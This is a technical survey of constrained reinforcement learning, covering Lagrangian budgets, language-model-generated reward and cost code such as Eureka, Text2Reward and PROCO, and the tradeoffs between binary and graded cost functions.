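# Language models that write cost functions as code for constrained reinforcement learning

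## Constrained reinforcement learning and the need for a cost function

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that gets more of it. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures how much the agent breaks a rule. The aim is to get as much reward as possible while keeping the cost within a limit. Someone has to write the function that computes this cost, and some researchers now use a large language model to do it. The model reads the rule in ordinary words and writes a short program, called *cost code*, that scores each situation. Few experiments have tested cost code directly, so much of the evidence comes from related work in which language models write reward functions or turn other kinds of rule into programs.

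Suppose a robot must drive across a floor to a goal without coming within 0.3 metres of any hazard. The *state* is the positions and speeds of everything that matters at one moment. The *action* is what the robot does next, here a combination of driving and turning. A *policy* assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. In practice the policy is a neural network, and training changes it. The *reward* scores progress towards the goal, and an *episode* is one run from start to finish.

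Researchers have used a nearly identical task for years. The first constrained level of Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task has eight hazards and episodes of 1,000 steps. Its reward at each step is β(D_last − D_now), where D_last and D_now are the distances to the goal before and after the step and β is a scaling factor. The robot also gets a bonus for reaching the goal. The hazards are flat circles that the robot can drive straight across, and only the cost reflects whether it does. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), the circles have a radius of 0.3 metres and the robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever it overlaps one. This is close to the owner's rule if you measure from the centre of the hazard.

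The cost changes what the robot does. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a faster benchmark of the same family, plots single episodes of such a task. A robot trained on reward alone drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while one trained under a constraint drove around most of the hazards and still reached 31.

### The budget

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. Tomilin and colleagues write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, r, c, d, γ⟩. S and A are the sets of states and actions, P gives the probability of each next state, r is the reward function, c the cost function and d the budget. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, shrinks amounts that arrive later. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The task is to find the policy π that solves

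maximise J_R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the work that introduced this family of tasks, dropped the discount and simply added up the costs over 1,000 steps, with a budget of 25. At a cost of 1 for each step spent too close, the robot may spend 25 steps of an average episode inside the forbidden zone. CRAX uses the same threshold.

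An obvious alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward instead of setting a budget. Ray and colleagues had two objections. First, nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to break the rule, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a penalty that eventually produces good behaviour does not ensure good behaviour during training. The announcement of their benchmark, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrates the problem of choosing a penalty with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the fares are high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

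CRAX directly compares subtracting costs from the reward with using an adjustable penalty, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. A learner with costs simply subtracted from its reward stayed within budget on 88 per cent of the easiest tasks, 38 per cent of the middle ones and 25 per cent of the hardest. With an adjustable penalty, the same learner stayed within budget on 88, 100 and 100 per cent. But it gave up some reward to do so, and it earned more than every other method that kept to the budget in only two of the 24 settings.

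### The Lagrange multiplier

The adjustable penalty is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. It turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

If a policy's cost exceeds the limit, J_C − d is positive and increasing λ lowers the expression without limit, so that policy cannot be the maximum. If the cost is below the limit, the λ that minimises the expression is 0 and only the reward remains. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, which deals with a different kind of constraint, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) point out that training with a fixed penalty weight is the special case in which the multiplier stays constant.

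Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average the total cost per episode. This is the measured cost.
2. Improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using reward minus λ times cost as the quantity to maximise.
3. Set λ to max(0, λ + η (measured cost − d)), where η is a small step size.
4. Go back to the first step with the new policy and the new λ.

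Suppose the robot's cost budget is 25, λ is 0.50 and η is 0.01. If a batch of episodes has an average cost of 40, the new multiplier is max(0, 0.50 + 0.01 × (40 − 25)) = 0.65. Consider a short cut that gains the robot 1.8 in reward but puts it inside the forbidden zone for three steps. The penalty for those steps was 1.5 at the old multiplier, so the short cut was worth taking, but it rises to 1.95 at the new one, which exceeds the reward. If the next batch averages 18, λ drops to 0.65 − 0.07 = 0.58. The maximum with 0 matters only when λ is near 0. For example, if λ is 0.05 and the measured cost is 10, the sum is −0.10. A negative multiplier would reward the robot for visiting hazards, so λ is set to 0 instead.

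Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, call this kind of update an idealised template, since working algorithms estimate the averages from samples and often alter the objective or the schedule. The developers of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, caution in *Lagrangian Methods* that a large step size or starting value for λ can leave the agent with little reward, and a small one can leave it breaking the constraint. The multiplier also tends to overshoot, because it responds to violations accumulated over past batches and stays high for a while after the robot has stopped breaking the constraint. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting oscillation as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier.

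*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the update above on the robot-and-goal task, with ten training runs at each of two budgets. At a budget of 25, the robot averaged a return (total reward) of 22.8 and a cost of 25.5. At a budget of 10, the cost fell to 9.1 and the return to 6.6. The method thus keeps the cost near the budget, sometimes slightly over it, and the choice of budget can determine how much of its task the robot does. A variant of the update, meant to damp the oscillation, did worse on this task at the budget of 10, with an average cost of 27.5, nearly three times the limit.

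### Average budgets and hard constraints

Read literally, the owner's rule allows no violations, while a budget of 25 allows an average of 25 violating steps per episode. The budget also doesn't restrict how those steps are distributed across episodes. A robot that spends 25 steps too close to hazards in every episode meets the budget, and so does one that has no violations in nine episodes out of ten and spends 250 steps too close in the tenth.

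Ray and colleagues mention stricter constraints: limits on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some amount, limits on the average cost of the worst few episodes, and separate limits for every state. Tomilin and colleagues report that an average-cost budget is still the most common choice in practice.

A hard constraint, meaning zero violations, corresponds to d = 0. Because costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if costly episodes have probability zero. The measured cost minus zero is also never negative, so the multiplier λ can rise but never fall, and every accident early in training permanently raises the penalty. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* notes that the original goal task was not designed with zero cost in mind. The eight hazards of 0.3 metres come from a later setting.

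Even a learner that ends up obeying a constraint will usually have violated it during training. Ray and colleagues observe that standard constrained reinforcement learning methods, which don't store past experience to learn from, must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them, which is harmless in a simulator.

### The missing function

The discussion so far assumes that the cost function c is given. This is reasonable in a benchmark, because the designers have written it. In the sample program in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, the command that advances the simulation by one step returns a cost along with the reward. For tasks with a speed limit, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) defines the cost as 1 when the agent's velocity exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. Designers can write such a test in one line because they know the exact speed and position of everything in the simulation.

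The robot's owner has only a sentence, which can look very different from a cost function. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water". The formula for this constraint counts the time steps at which the agent stands in lava and has not stood in water at any earlier step, and requires the count to equal 0. The owner's rule looks easier to write as a formula, but it does not specify whether to measure the 0.3 metres from the hazard's edge or its centre, or from which part of the robot.

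It does not mention a budget either. Yang and colleagues let both the cost function and the budget depend on the text, because some rules contain a number. One of their rules allows the agent to walk on lava up to five times. Where the text gives no number, a person has to choose one, and Spoor and colleagues' results suggest that the choice matters.

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, explain why writing these functions by hand is expensive. Each rule needs its own, and each takes knowledge of the particular task. To write a cost function for "stay away from things that could damage you", one must already know every harmful object in the environment. They then state the problem formally. They remove the known cost function from the model and put in its place a set X of rules in natural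 language and a mapping M, which sends each rule x to a cost function Cˣ:

M : x ↦ Cˣ, where Cˣ : S × A → {0, 1}

For the robot, x is the owner's sentence, and Cˣ(s, a) is 1 if the nearest hazard is less than 0.3 metres away and 0 otherwise. A graded cost would grow as the robot came closer. The agent receives x but never sees the true Cˣ. Cˣ depends only on the current state and action, so a rule like the one about lava and water fits this form only if the state records where the agent has been.

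A mistake in M directly affects training. For example, if M returns a function equal to 0 everywhere, the measured cost is 0 in every batch, the multiplier falls to 0, and the training log shows the robot within its budget even as it drives over hazards. Ray and colleagues addressed the more general worry that constraints merely move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. They replied that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They also conjectured that prohibitions transfer between tasks better than goals do, since "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. This is a fair argument for keeping the two functions separate, but it does not ensure that the cost function is correct.

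Language models also write cost functions in the broader sense used by control engineers, for whom "cost" means the whole quantity that a controller minimises, task included. *CoRAL* (Cicek, Er and Oguz, 2026) describes a system for robot arms in which a language model writes such a function for a motion planner. The example given adds up the squared distance between an object and its target, a penalty for every moment the arm isn't touching something, and a penalty for effort, each with a weight that the language model picks. The first term is a reward with its sign reversed. There is no budget, so the planner always benefits from lowering the total. In constrained reinforcement learning, the cost covers only violations of the rule, and the agent gains nothing by reducing it further once it is under d.

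There are two main ways to supply the missing Cˣ. In the first, a language model writes the function as a program over the state. The framework *E²CFD* (2024) takes this approach, and its developers tested it on a version of the robot-and-goal task with hazards in fixed places. The second uses a learned cost classifier, a trained model that predicts from data whether the agent has broken the rule. Lou and colleagues' method takes the second approach. It converts the rule and a short text description of the robot's situation into vectors, and predicts a violation when the vectors are similar enough.

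## How a language model turns rule text into cost code

The methods for producing cost code come largely from earlier work in which language models wrote reward functions. *Reward code* is a program that scores progress on a task, as cost code scores violations of a rule. Two systems from 2023, Eureka and Text2Reward, showed how to get usable reward code from a language model, and many later systems are variations on them.

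### Reward code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 to write reward functions for 29 simulated robot tasks, from walking to handling objects with two robot hands. The prompt contained a task description and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the state and the actions. It left out the reward function that human experts had written for the task. The source code shows the model which quantities exist and under what names, for example that `fingertip_pos` holds the positions of the fingertips. Eureka then repeats a loop:

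1. The model writes 16 candidate reward functions from the same prompt.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate that runs without errors.
3. A separate task score, such as the rate at which the hands complete the task, ranks the trained policies.
4. A script summarises the best candidate's training run as text. The summary lists the task score and the value of each component of the reward at intervals during training.
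5. The model receives the best candidate with this summary and writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues made five runs per task, each with five rounds. Writing many candidates at once guards against crashes, because the chance that every program fails shrinks exponentially as the number of candidates grows. With 16 candidates, at least one ran in the first round in every environment. The summary helps because a single score doesn't show which part of a reward function needs changing. If the fingertips reach the object but the object never turns, the reaching component rises during training while the turning component stays flat, so the model can rewrite the turning component and leave the other alone. Eureka's reward functions outperformed those of the human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent.

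*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaced the source code with a compact description of the environment. The description lists the robot and the objects as Python classes, with a type and a comment for each attribute. The prompt also describes helper functions, such as those for computing distances, and can include a solved example from a similar task. The system runs each program and returns any error messages to the model. This feedback reduced the share of faulty programs from 10 per cent to nearly zero.

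Text2Reward revises its reward code using a person's feedback, whereas Eureka uses a task score. The person watches a video of the trained robot and comments in ordinary language, without seeing the code. In one example, a four-legged robot was supposed to lie down but lay upside down. The user pointed this out, the model rewrote the reward, and the robot lay down correctly under the next policy. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards did about as well as expert-written ones or better. On six new movement tasks, such as a back flip, success rates were between 94 and 100 per cent.

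Later researchers have mostly changed how the loop searches and what feedback the model gets. Eureka builds each round only on the best candidate from the previous round, so one bad round can set back the search. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a pool of the five best reward functions so far, and uses different prompts for trying new ideas, making cautious repairs and combining two good candidates. On a scale where the experts' reward functions score 1, R2E averaged 2.49 on six tasks and Eureka 1.46, with the same language model. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a full policy for every candidate. It first tests whether a reward function ranks recorded robot trajectories in a sensible order, and trains full policies only in the last stage. *RDA* (2026) replaces Eureka's numerical summary with an analysis of images of the robot's behaviour.

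The choice of method still matters with newer language models. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Eureka-style loop using GPT-6 Astra with a system that also generates a reference movement for the robot to imitate, and revises both the reward code and the movement. In a user study, the Eureka-style loop averaged a rating of 2.10 and the full system 3.97. A version that generated the movement once and never revised it reached 3.60, so most of the gain came from having a movement to imitate. Prompt wording has changed less than the models. The system prompt in *MLREF* (2026), a method for reusing parts of earlier reward functions, opens with the same sentences as one that Eureka's developers published in 2024.

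*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the most systematic comparison so far, casts doubt on many of the refinements. It puts 14 methods into a common framework, compares six of them and tests 30 design choices separately. Only four choices clearly helped, including summarising the feedback and showing the model its last four turns. Extra rounds helped less and less, probably because most reward functions are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. High scores also didn't guarantee acceptable behaviour. One robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

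### From a rule to a program

In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to costs, a use of language models they describe as "largely underexplored". Their method, PROCO, trains a policy from recorded data without new trials. The recordings contain few violations or none, so the learner can't tell from them what a violation looks like. A person describes violations in words, and a language model turns the description into a program that labels both the recorded states and simulated continuations of them.

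The prompt contains an explanation of the numbers in the robot's observation, the rule, and an instruction. Under the instruction, the model must write a Python function, `get_cost(observation)`, that returns 0 if the observation is safe and 1 otherwise. The model must also be "a little more conservative" than the rule and mark some situations that only come close to a violation. The instruction begins with a statement that the model is an expert Python coder, but this statement made only a marginal difference to the results.

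In one of the tasks, Push2 from Safety-Gymnasium, a robot pushes a box among hazards and pillars. The first sentence of the task's rule nearly matches the one from the robot's owner: "If you are within 0.3 meters of hazard, it is unsafe." The second forbids contact with a pillar and defines contact as being very close to it.

The robot does not observe positions. It has a simulated radar that gives 16 readings for each kind of object, one for every 22.5 degrees around the robot. If an object in that direction is d metres away, and d is at most 3, the reading is

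r = (3 − d)/3

A reading of 0 means the object is 3 metres away, and readings closer to 1 mean closer objects. The last 48 numbers of the observation are the hazard, pillar and box readings, in that order. According to the prompt, the robot has no collision sensor. The distance is not zero when the robot touches an object, because the object has a radius, generally no more than 0.3 metres.

From this, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a function that, without its comments and input checks, amounts to the following:

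```python
def get_cost(observation):
    hazards = observation[-48:-32]
    pillars = observation[-32:-16]
    if max(hazards) >= 0.90 or max(pillars) >= 0.85:
        return 1
    return 0
```

Solving the radar formula for d gives d = 3(1 − r), which converts the two thresholds to metres:

- Hazards: 3 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.30 m
- Pillars: 3 × (1 − 0.85) = 0.45 m

An object 0.40 metres away has a reading of about 0.87. The cost is 1 if the object is a pillar and 0 if it is a hazard.

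The hazard threshold equals the limit in the rule, with no safety margin, although the instruction asked for one and the function's comments describe its rules as conservative. The pillar rule contains no number, so the model had to invent one. The radar apparently measures the distance to an object's centre, so with a pillar radius of up to 0.3 metres, the pillar threshold leaves at least 0.15 metres for the robot's body and any margin. Whether this is enough depends on the size of the robot, which the prompt doesn't give. On a different task, where the rule sets a top speed of 2.3415, the model followed the same instruction and set the threshold 5 per cent below the limit. Xue and colleagues had the model revise the Push2 function twice, and the version they accepted has wider margins for both kinds of object.

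The explanation of the observation is as much a part of the specification as the rule. Eureka's source code and Text2Reward's classes contain meaningful names, but in Push2 the model has to find the hazards by counting backwards through a list of unnamed numbers. If the prompt writer had swapped hazards and pillars in the explanation, the function would still have run, but it would have applied each threshold to the wrong objects.

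A model can also work out the mathematics before it writes code. *Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models* (2026) does this for trajectory optimisation, in which a solver computes a whole path at once instead of learning by trial and error. The model first adds the text requirement to the existing problem as a formula. In a second query, it converts the formula into code and inserts the code into a prepared program. The same two steps could be useful for cost code, since a person can check "d < 0.3" more easily than a comparison of radar readings, but the method has so far been used only for path planning.

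### Prohibitions instead of goals

A prompt for cost code can look almost like a prompt for reward code, but errors in cost code can be harder to notice. If a model leaves the distance to the goal out of a reward function, the robot wanders around and the error is obvious from the results. But a Push2 cost function that leaves out the pillars gives every collision with a pillar a cost of 0, the same as permitted behaviour, so the robot can bump into pillars whenever this helps it push the box. As with a function that always returns 0, the problem doesn't show up in the training log.

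Choosing between candidate cost functions is also much harder than choosing between reward functions. Eureka ranks reward functions by the task scores of the policies they produce. Cost functions would have to be ranked by how often the trained robot breaks the rule, but counting these violations requires the true cost function, which is missing. Ranking by task success instead would favor functions that miss violations. A function that always returns 0, for example, would often come first because it lets the robot ignore the rule completely.

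Some reward design methods, such as *RDA*, have a model judge images of the robot instead of using a task score. This may not be precise enough for many rules. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* had two people rate videos of trained robots for task completion. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's scores on simple manipulation tasks, but only 0.36 on tasks that involve assisting a patient and 0.26 on tasks for humanoid robots. In the last two groups, success depends on things that are hard to judge from video, such as contact force. The study had only two raters, but it would probably also be hard to tell from an image whether a robot is 0.29 or 0.31 metres from a hazard.

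Eureka's text summaries can also mislead if the program is a cost function. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which extends Eureka to real robots, reproduces the advice that the model receives with each summary. If a component's value hardly changes during training, the model should consider rescaling, rewriting or discarding it. This makes sense for a reward, because the robot learns nothing from a constant component. But a cost that stays at 0 can mean either that the robot obeys the rule or that the function misses violations. The summary looks the same in both cases, and discarding the component would be a mistake in the first.

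The scale of a cost function's output matters. Multiplying a reward function by 10 doesn't change the best policy. But if you multiply a cost of 1 per violating step by 10 and leave the budget at 25, the robot may break the rule on an average of only 2.5 steps per episode instead of 25.

Conventions for writing reward code can cause problems in cost functions. DrEureka recommends using exponential functions to bring rewards into a fixed range. Suppose a model follows this advice and defines the cost as exp(−d), where d is the distance to the nearest hazard in metres. At 3 metres the cost is about 0.05 per step, which looks negligible but adds up to about 50 over an episode of 1,000 steps. A robot that stayed at that distance would accumulate twice the budget of 25 without ever coming near a hazard. Xue and colleagues avoid such problems by asking for an output of 0 or 1 and setting the budget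 to zero, since a total of zero remains zero at any scale.

### Rules that need memory

The function `get_cost(observation)` receives one observation at a time, so it can't express a rule about the past. An example is "do not step on lava after touching water". Standing on lava is fine for a robot that is still dry and forbidden for one that has touched water, however long ago. The program has to remember which it is:

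```python
class NoLavaAfterWater:
    def reset(self):
        self.touched_water = False

    def cost(self, state):
        violation = state.on_lava and self.touched_water
        if state.on_water:
            self.touched_water = True
        return 1 if violation else 0
```

The training program must call `reset` at the start of every episode and `cost` once at every step. Without the reset, a robot that touched water in one episode would start the next one already banned from the lava. The order of the lines determines the result in a case the rule doesn't settle. Because the function tests for a violation before it updates the flag, a robot that first touches water while standing on lava incurs no cost on that step. Yang and colleagues' rule, which forbids lava until the agent has visited water, needs nearly the same program, with `not self.touched_water` in the test for a violation.

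The robot's policy needs the flag as well, because two moments can have identical sensor readings but different costs, and a policy that depends only on the readings can't treat them differently. The usual remedy is to add the flag to the state. In simulators that run many copies of the environment in parallel, as Eureka's does, each copy needs its own flag. A method like PROCO would have to store the flag with each recorded observation, because its simulated continuations can begin mid-episode.

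The language model doesn't have to write the memory itself. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a *reward machine*, an automaton that moves between a small number of internal states and issues rewards or penalties as events occur. The model only identifies what the restriction is about. Given an instruction to be careful not to bump into plants, it extracts "plants", and the system turns this into a proposition that is true or false at each step. The reward machine monitors these propositions and issues a penalty for a violation. This leaves less code for the model to get wrong. However, the plant example needs no memory, and the method uses penalties instead of a cost and a budget, so it is only indirect evidence that language models can handle rules about the past in cost code.

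### Safety terms in the reward

A language model can write reward code that already takes the rule into account, without a separate cost function. Ma and colleagues took this approach in DrEureka, which trains robots in simulation and then runs them in the real world. They argue that Eureka's selection by task score favours reward functions without safety terms, because a robot can often score higher in simulation by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally. Adding safety terms afterwards means writing them by hand, and a term with too much weight can make the robot overly cautious. They therefore put a safety instruction in the prompt and let the language model balance safety against the task.

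One task was to make a four-legged robot run at 2 metres per second. The safety instruction was to move steadily and smoothly, keeping the torso level and at a certain height and the legs within their joint limits. The resulting reward function multiplies five terms, for speed, height, orientation, smoothness and joint limits. The joint-limit term is 1 minus a violation indicator, so it is 0 if any joint is beyond its limit and 1 otherwise, which effectively makes it a binary cost function inside the reward. Because the terms are multiplied, the reward is 0 on any step where a joint is beyond its limit, however fast the robot runs.

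To measure the effect of the instruction, Ma and colleagues removed it from the prompt. The model then wrote a reward for speed with penalties for abrupt changes of action and for rotation of the body. They trained policies on both reward functions, without the randomised physics that the complete method uses, and measured how fast the robot ran:

| Prompt | Speed in simulation | Speed of the real robot |
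|---|---|---|
| With safety instruction | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| Without safety instruction | 1.83 m/s | 0.0 m/s |

Without the instruction, the simulated robot dragged three of its feet and its hip along the ground, and the real robot fell face-first at the starting line.

A few sentences about safety can evidently change reward code in ways that matter a lot. The experiment is weaker evidence about obedience to rules, because the instruction included posture hints that would help any robot walk, and the experiment measured speed rather than how often a joint exceeded its limit. It also didn't test a separate cost function, so it can't show whether that works better than putting safety in the reward.

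The weights on safety terms in reward code don't indicate how much violation will result, a drawback that Ray and colleagues also saw in fixed penalties. For a task in which the robot balances on a yoga ball, the DrEureka prompt includes an instruction to keep the safety terms small and a suggested factor of about 0.00001 for motor torque. In one round the model increased the weight on smooth movement from 0.1 to 0.5, and it may change the weights again in the next round if that improves the task score. With a separate cost function and a budget, the model can revise the reward without changing the rule.

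The crowd navigation experiments by Zhao and colleagues illustrate how much can depend on the reward function when there is no budget. With randomised human behaviour, robots trained on Eureka's rewards collided with someone in about 10.0 per cent of the tests, compared with 7.9 per cent for CrowdNav++, an established method, and 4.5 per cent for EvoNav. EvoNav was clearly the safest of the three, but its collision rate resulted from the search rather than from a limit someone had chosen.

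Some safety requirements don't suit a separate cost. A program can count violations of "Stay 0.3 metres from hazards", but "Move smoothly" has no obvious point where a violation begins, so a designer would have to invent both a threshold and a budget to turn it into a cost. A reward term is probably the more natural choice for requirements like this.

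## Binary and graded cost code

The Push2 cost function written by o4-mini returns 1 whether the robot is 0.29 metres from a hazard or right on top of it. A graded function could instead return a number that depends on the distance. Robots trained with the binary and graded functions can behave differently even if both functions classify the same positions as violations.

### Four ways to score one rule

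Let d be the distance in metres from the robot to the nearest hazard. The binary cost is an indicator:

c_binary = 1 if d < 0.3, otherwise 0

The simplest graded cost is the depth, which is how far the robot has gone into the forbidden zone:

c_depth = max(0, 0.3 − d)

Both are 0 for as long as the robot keeps the rule. A graded cost can also begin before the boundary, for example at 0.5 metres:

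c_early = max(0, 0.5 − d)

The fourth form is a signed score, which is negative when the robot breaks the rule and otherwise measures how much room it has to spare:

φ = d − 0.3

Control engineers use signed scores as *barrier functions*. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines the safe set as all states where the barrier function φ is at least 0. Temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events, has a similar score called *robustness*. For the rule "always stay 0.3 metres away", the robustness of an episode is the lowest value of d − 0.3. If the robot's closest approach was 0.42 metres, the robustness is 0.12, and if it was 0.25 metres, the robustness is −0.05.

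| Distance d | Binary | Depth | Early | Signed score φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 m | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.29 m | 1 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| 0.15 m | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| 0 m | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.30 |

The signed score φ contains the most information, because the binary cost and the depth can both be computed from it. The binary cost is 1 exactly when φ is negative, and the depth is max(0, −φ). The binary cost shows only whether φ is negative, so φ can't be recovered from it.

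### What each form makes cheap

Constrained reinforcement learning normally adds up the cost over an episode, so the form of the cost determines which violations add little to the total. Suppose the robot drives straight across a forbidden zone 0.6 metres wide, and a binary cost adds 1 for each step inside. At 0.1 metres per step the crossing takes six steps and adds 6, while at 0.3 metres per step it takes two steps and adds 2. With a budget of 25, the slow robot can make four crossings per episode and the fast one twelve.

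The depth cost still gives the faster robot a lower total. If the slow robot's six positions are evenly spaced, their depths are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to 0.90. The fast robot has two positions with a depth of 0.15 each, so its total is 0.30, again a third as much. Multiplying the binary cost by the distance travelled in each step gives both robots the same total, 0.6. Another option is to add a cost of 1 for each entry into the zone, which requires the program to track whether the robot was already inside. The right choice depends on the hazard, which the owner's rule doesn't specify. Counting steps is reasonable for a hot surface, since a quick crossing probably does less harm, but speed makes things worse if the hazard is a glass vase.

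The depth cost makes many slight violations equivalent to one severe violation, although the owner said "never". Thirty steps at 0.29 metres from the hazard's centre cost 30 × 0.01 = 0.30, the same as one step at the centre. Under the binary cost, those thirty steps cost thirty times as much as the one step at the centre.

In principle these trades disappear when the budget is 0, because no violation is allowed and the binary and depth costs permit exactly the same policies. Training may still go very differently. Suppose the robot takes the short cut from the first section once per episode, gaining 1.8 in reward for three steps inside the zone. With a binary cost, the short cut is no longer worthwhile once the multiplier λ exceeds 1.8/3 = 0.6. If λ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.01, each batch adds 0.03, so λ reaches 0.6 in about 20 batches. If the cost is the depth and the three steps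 are 0.29 metres from the centre, λ has to exceed 1.8/0.03 = 60 but each batch adds only 0.0003, so it takes about 200,000 batches. A designer can multiply the depth by 100 to speed this up, but a step at the centre then has a cost of 30.

Summing a signed score is worse, because safe steps can offset unsafe ones. If the cost is −φ, one step at the centre adds 0.30 to the total and one step at 0.60 metres subtracts 0.30.

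Some methods avoid the exchange rate by not summing violations. Xue and colleagues use the largest violation the robot will reach from a given state onwards, and call the state feasible if some policy keeps that maximum at or below 0. Thirty steps at 0.29 metres and one step at the centre are then both infeasible. This test depends only on the sign of the violation, so a two-valued score is enough.

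### Sparse costs and missing warnings

A binary cost is sparse. It is 0 at most steps and doesn't rise as the robot approaches a hazard, so any warning has to come from the *cost critic*, a neural network that estimates how much cost will follow from a given state and action. If a robot is heading for a hazard at full speed, a good critic's estimate is already high when the robot is still a metre away. The critic therefore turns a binary cost into a graded signal, provided that its training data includes enough violations.

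Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, studied an extreme case. Their recorded episodes had at most one cost of 1, at the first unsafe step, where the recording stopped. In a driving task, a critic trained on these labels gave estimates near zero almost everywhere, even when the car was already dangerously close to another vehicle. Their remedy spreads the cost over the steps leading up to the violation. A second network predicts the episode's total cost from what has happened so far, and each rise in the prediction becomes the cost of that step. If the predictions are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, the costs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They still add up to 1, so every policy that met the budget before still meets it. (This holds for plain sums. With a discount factor, moving a cost earlier makes it larger.)

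The redistributed costs reduced violations about fivefold on the driving task and a robot-arm task, without a statistically significant loss of reward. Gelo and colleagues counted violations in 1,000 new episodes using the true binary labels, so the redistributed costs did not affect how violations were counted. Cost code usually gives a denser signal than their binary labels, because it returns 1 at every step inside the zone and the episode continues. Grading it may well reduce violations by less.

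Binary signals can also disable methods that depend on disagreement between several critics. *COP-Q* (2026), a method for robot control, lost its safety advantage over a simpler baseline when its safety signal became binary and sparse, and training was particularly unstable for a hopping robot and a humanoid. The critics' safety estimates had become too similar for the method's calculations to remain stable. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also relies on disagreement. It trains four cost critics and uses the higher of two randomly sampled estimates, so that a single low estimate is less likely to make an action look safe. If no critic has learned about a violation, however, the higher estimate will also be near 0.

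Raising the multiplier λ can't correct a cost model trained on data with no unsafe events. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a budget of 0. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. Because the data contained no unsafe events, the learned cost model predicts 0 for both. The unsafe action then scores 1 − λ × 0 = 1 and the safe one scores 0, whatever λ is. Real violations keep pushing λ up, but the policy never changes. Cost code would help in this example because a program can return 1 for a state that nobody has recorded, though a critic that has to predict costs several steps ahead still needs examples.

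### Why critics underestimate cost

Critics tend to underestimate future cost even when they have plenty of violations to learn from. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to learners minimising noisy estimates. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 5, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 4 or 6. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two will be 4 three times out of four. If the learner always picks the action with the lower estimate, the chosen estimates therefore average 4.5. The critic then uses these low numbers to estimate the cost of earlier states, so the error accumulates.

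To measure the bias, they compared the critics' estimates during training with the true values, obtained by averaging the discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. They tested two standard methods: CPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy, and PID Lagrangian, a version of the multiplier method with a more elaborate update. Both consistently underestimated the cost across environments. They reported the size of the gap only in graphs.

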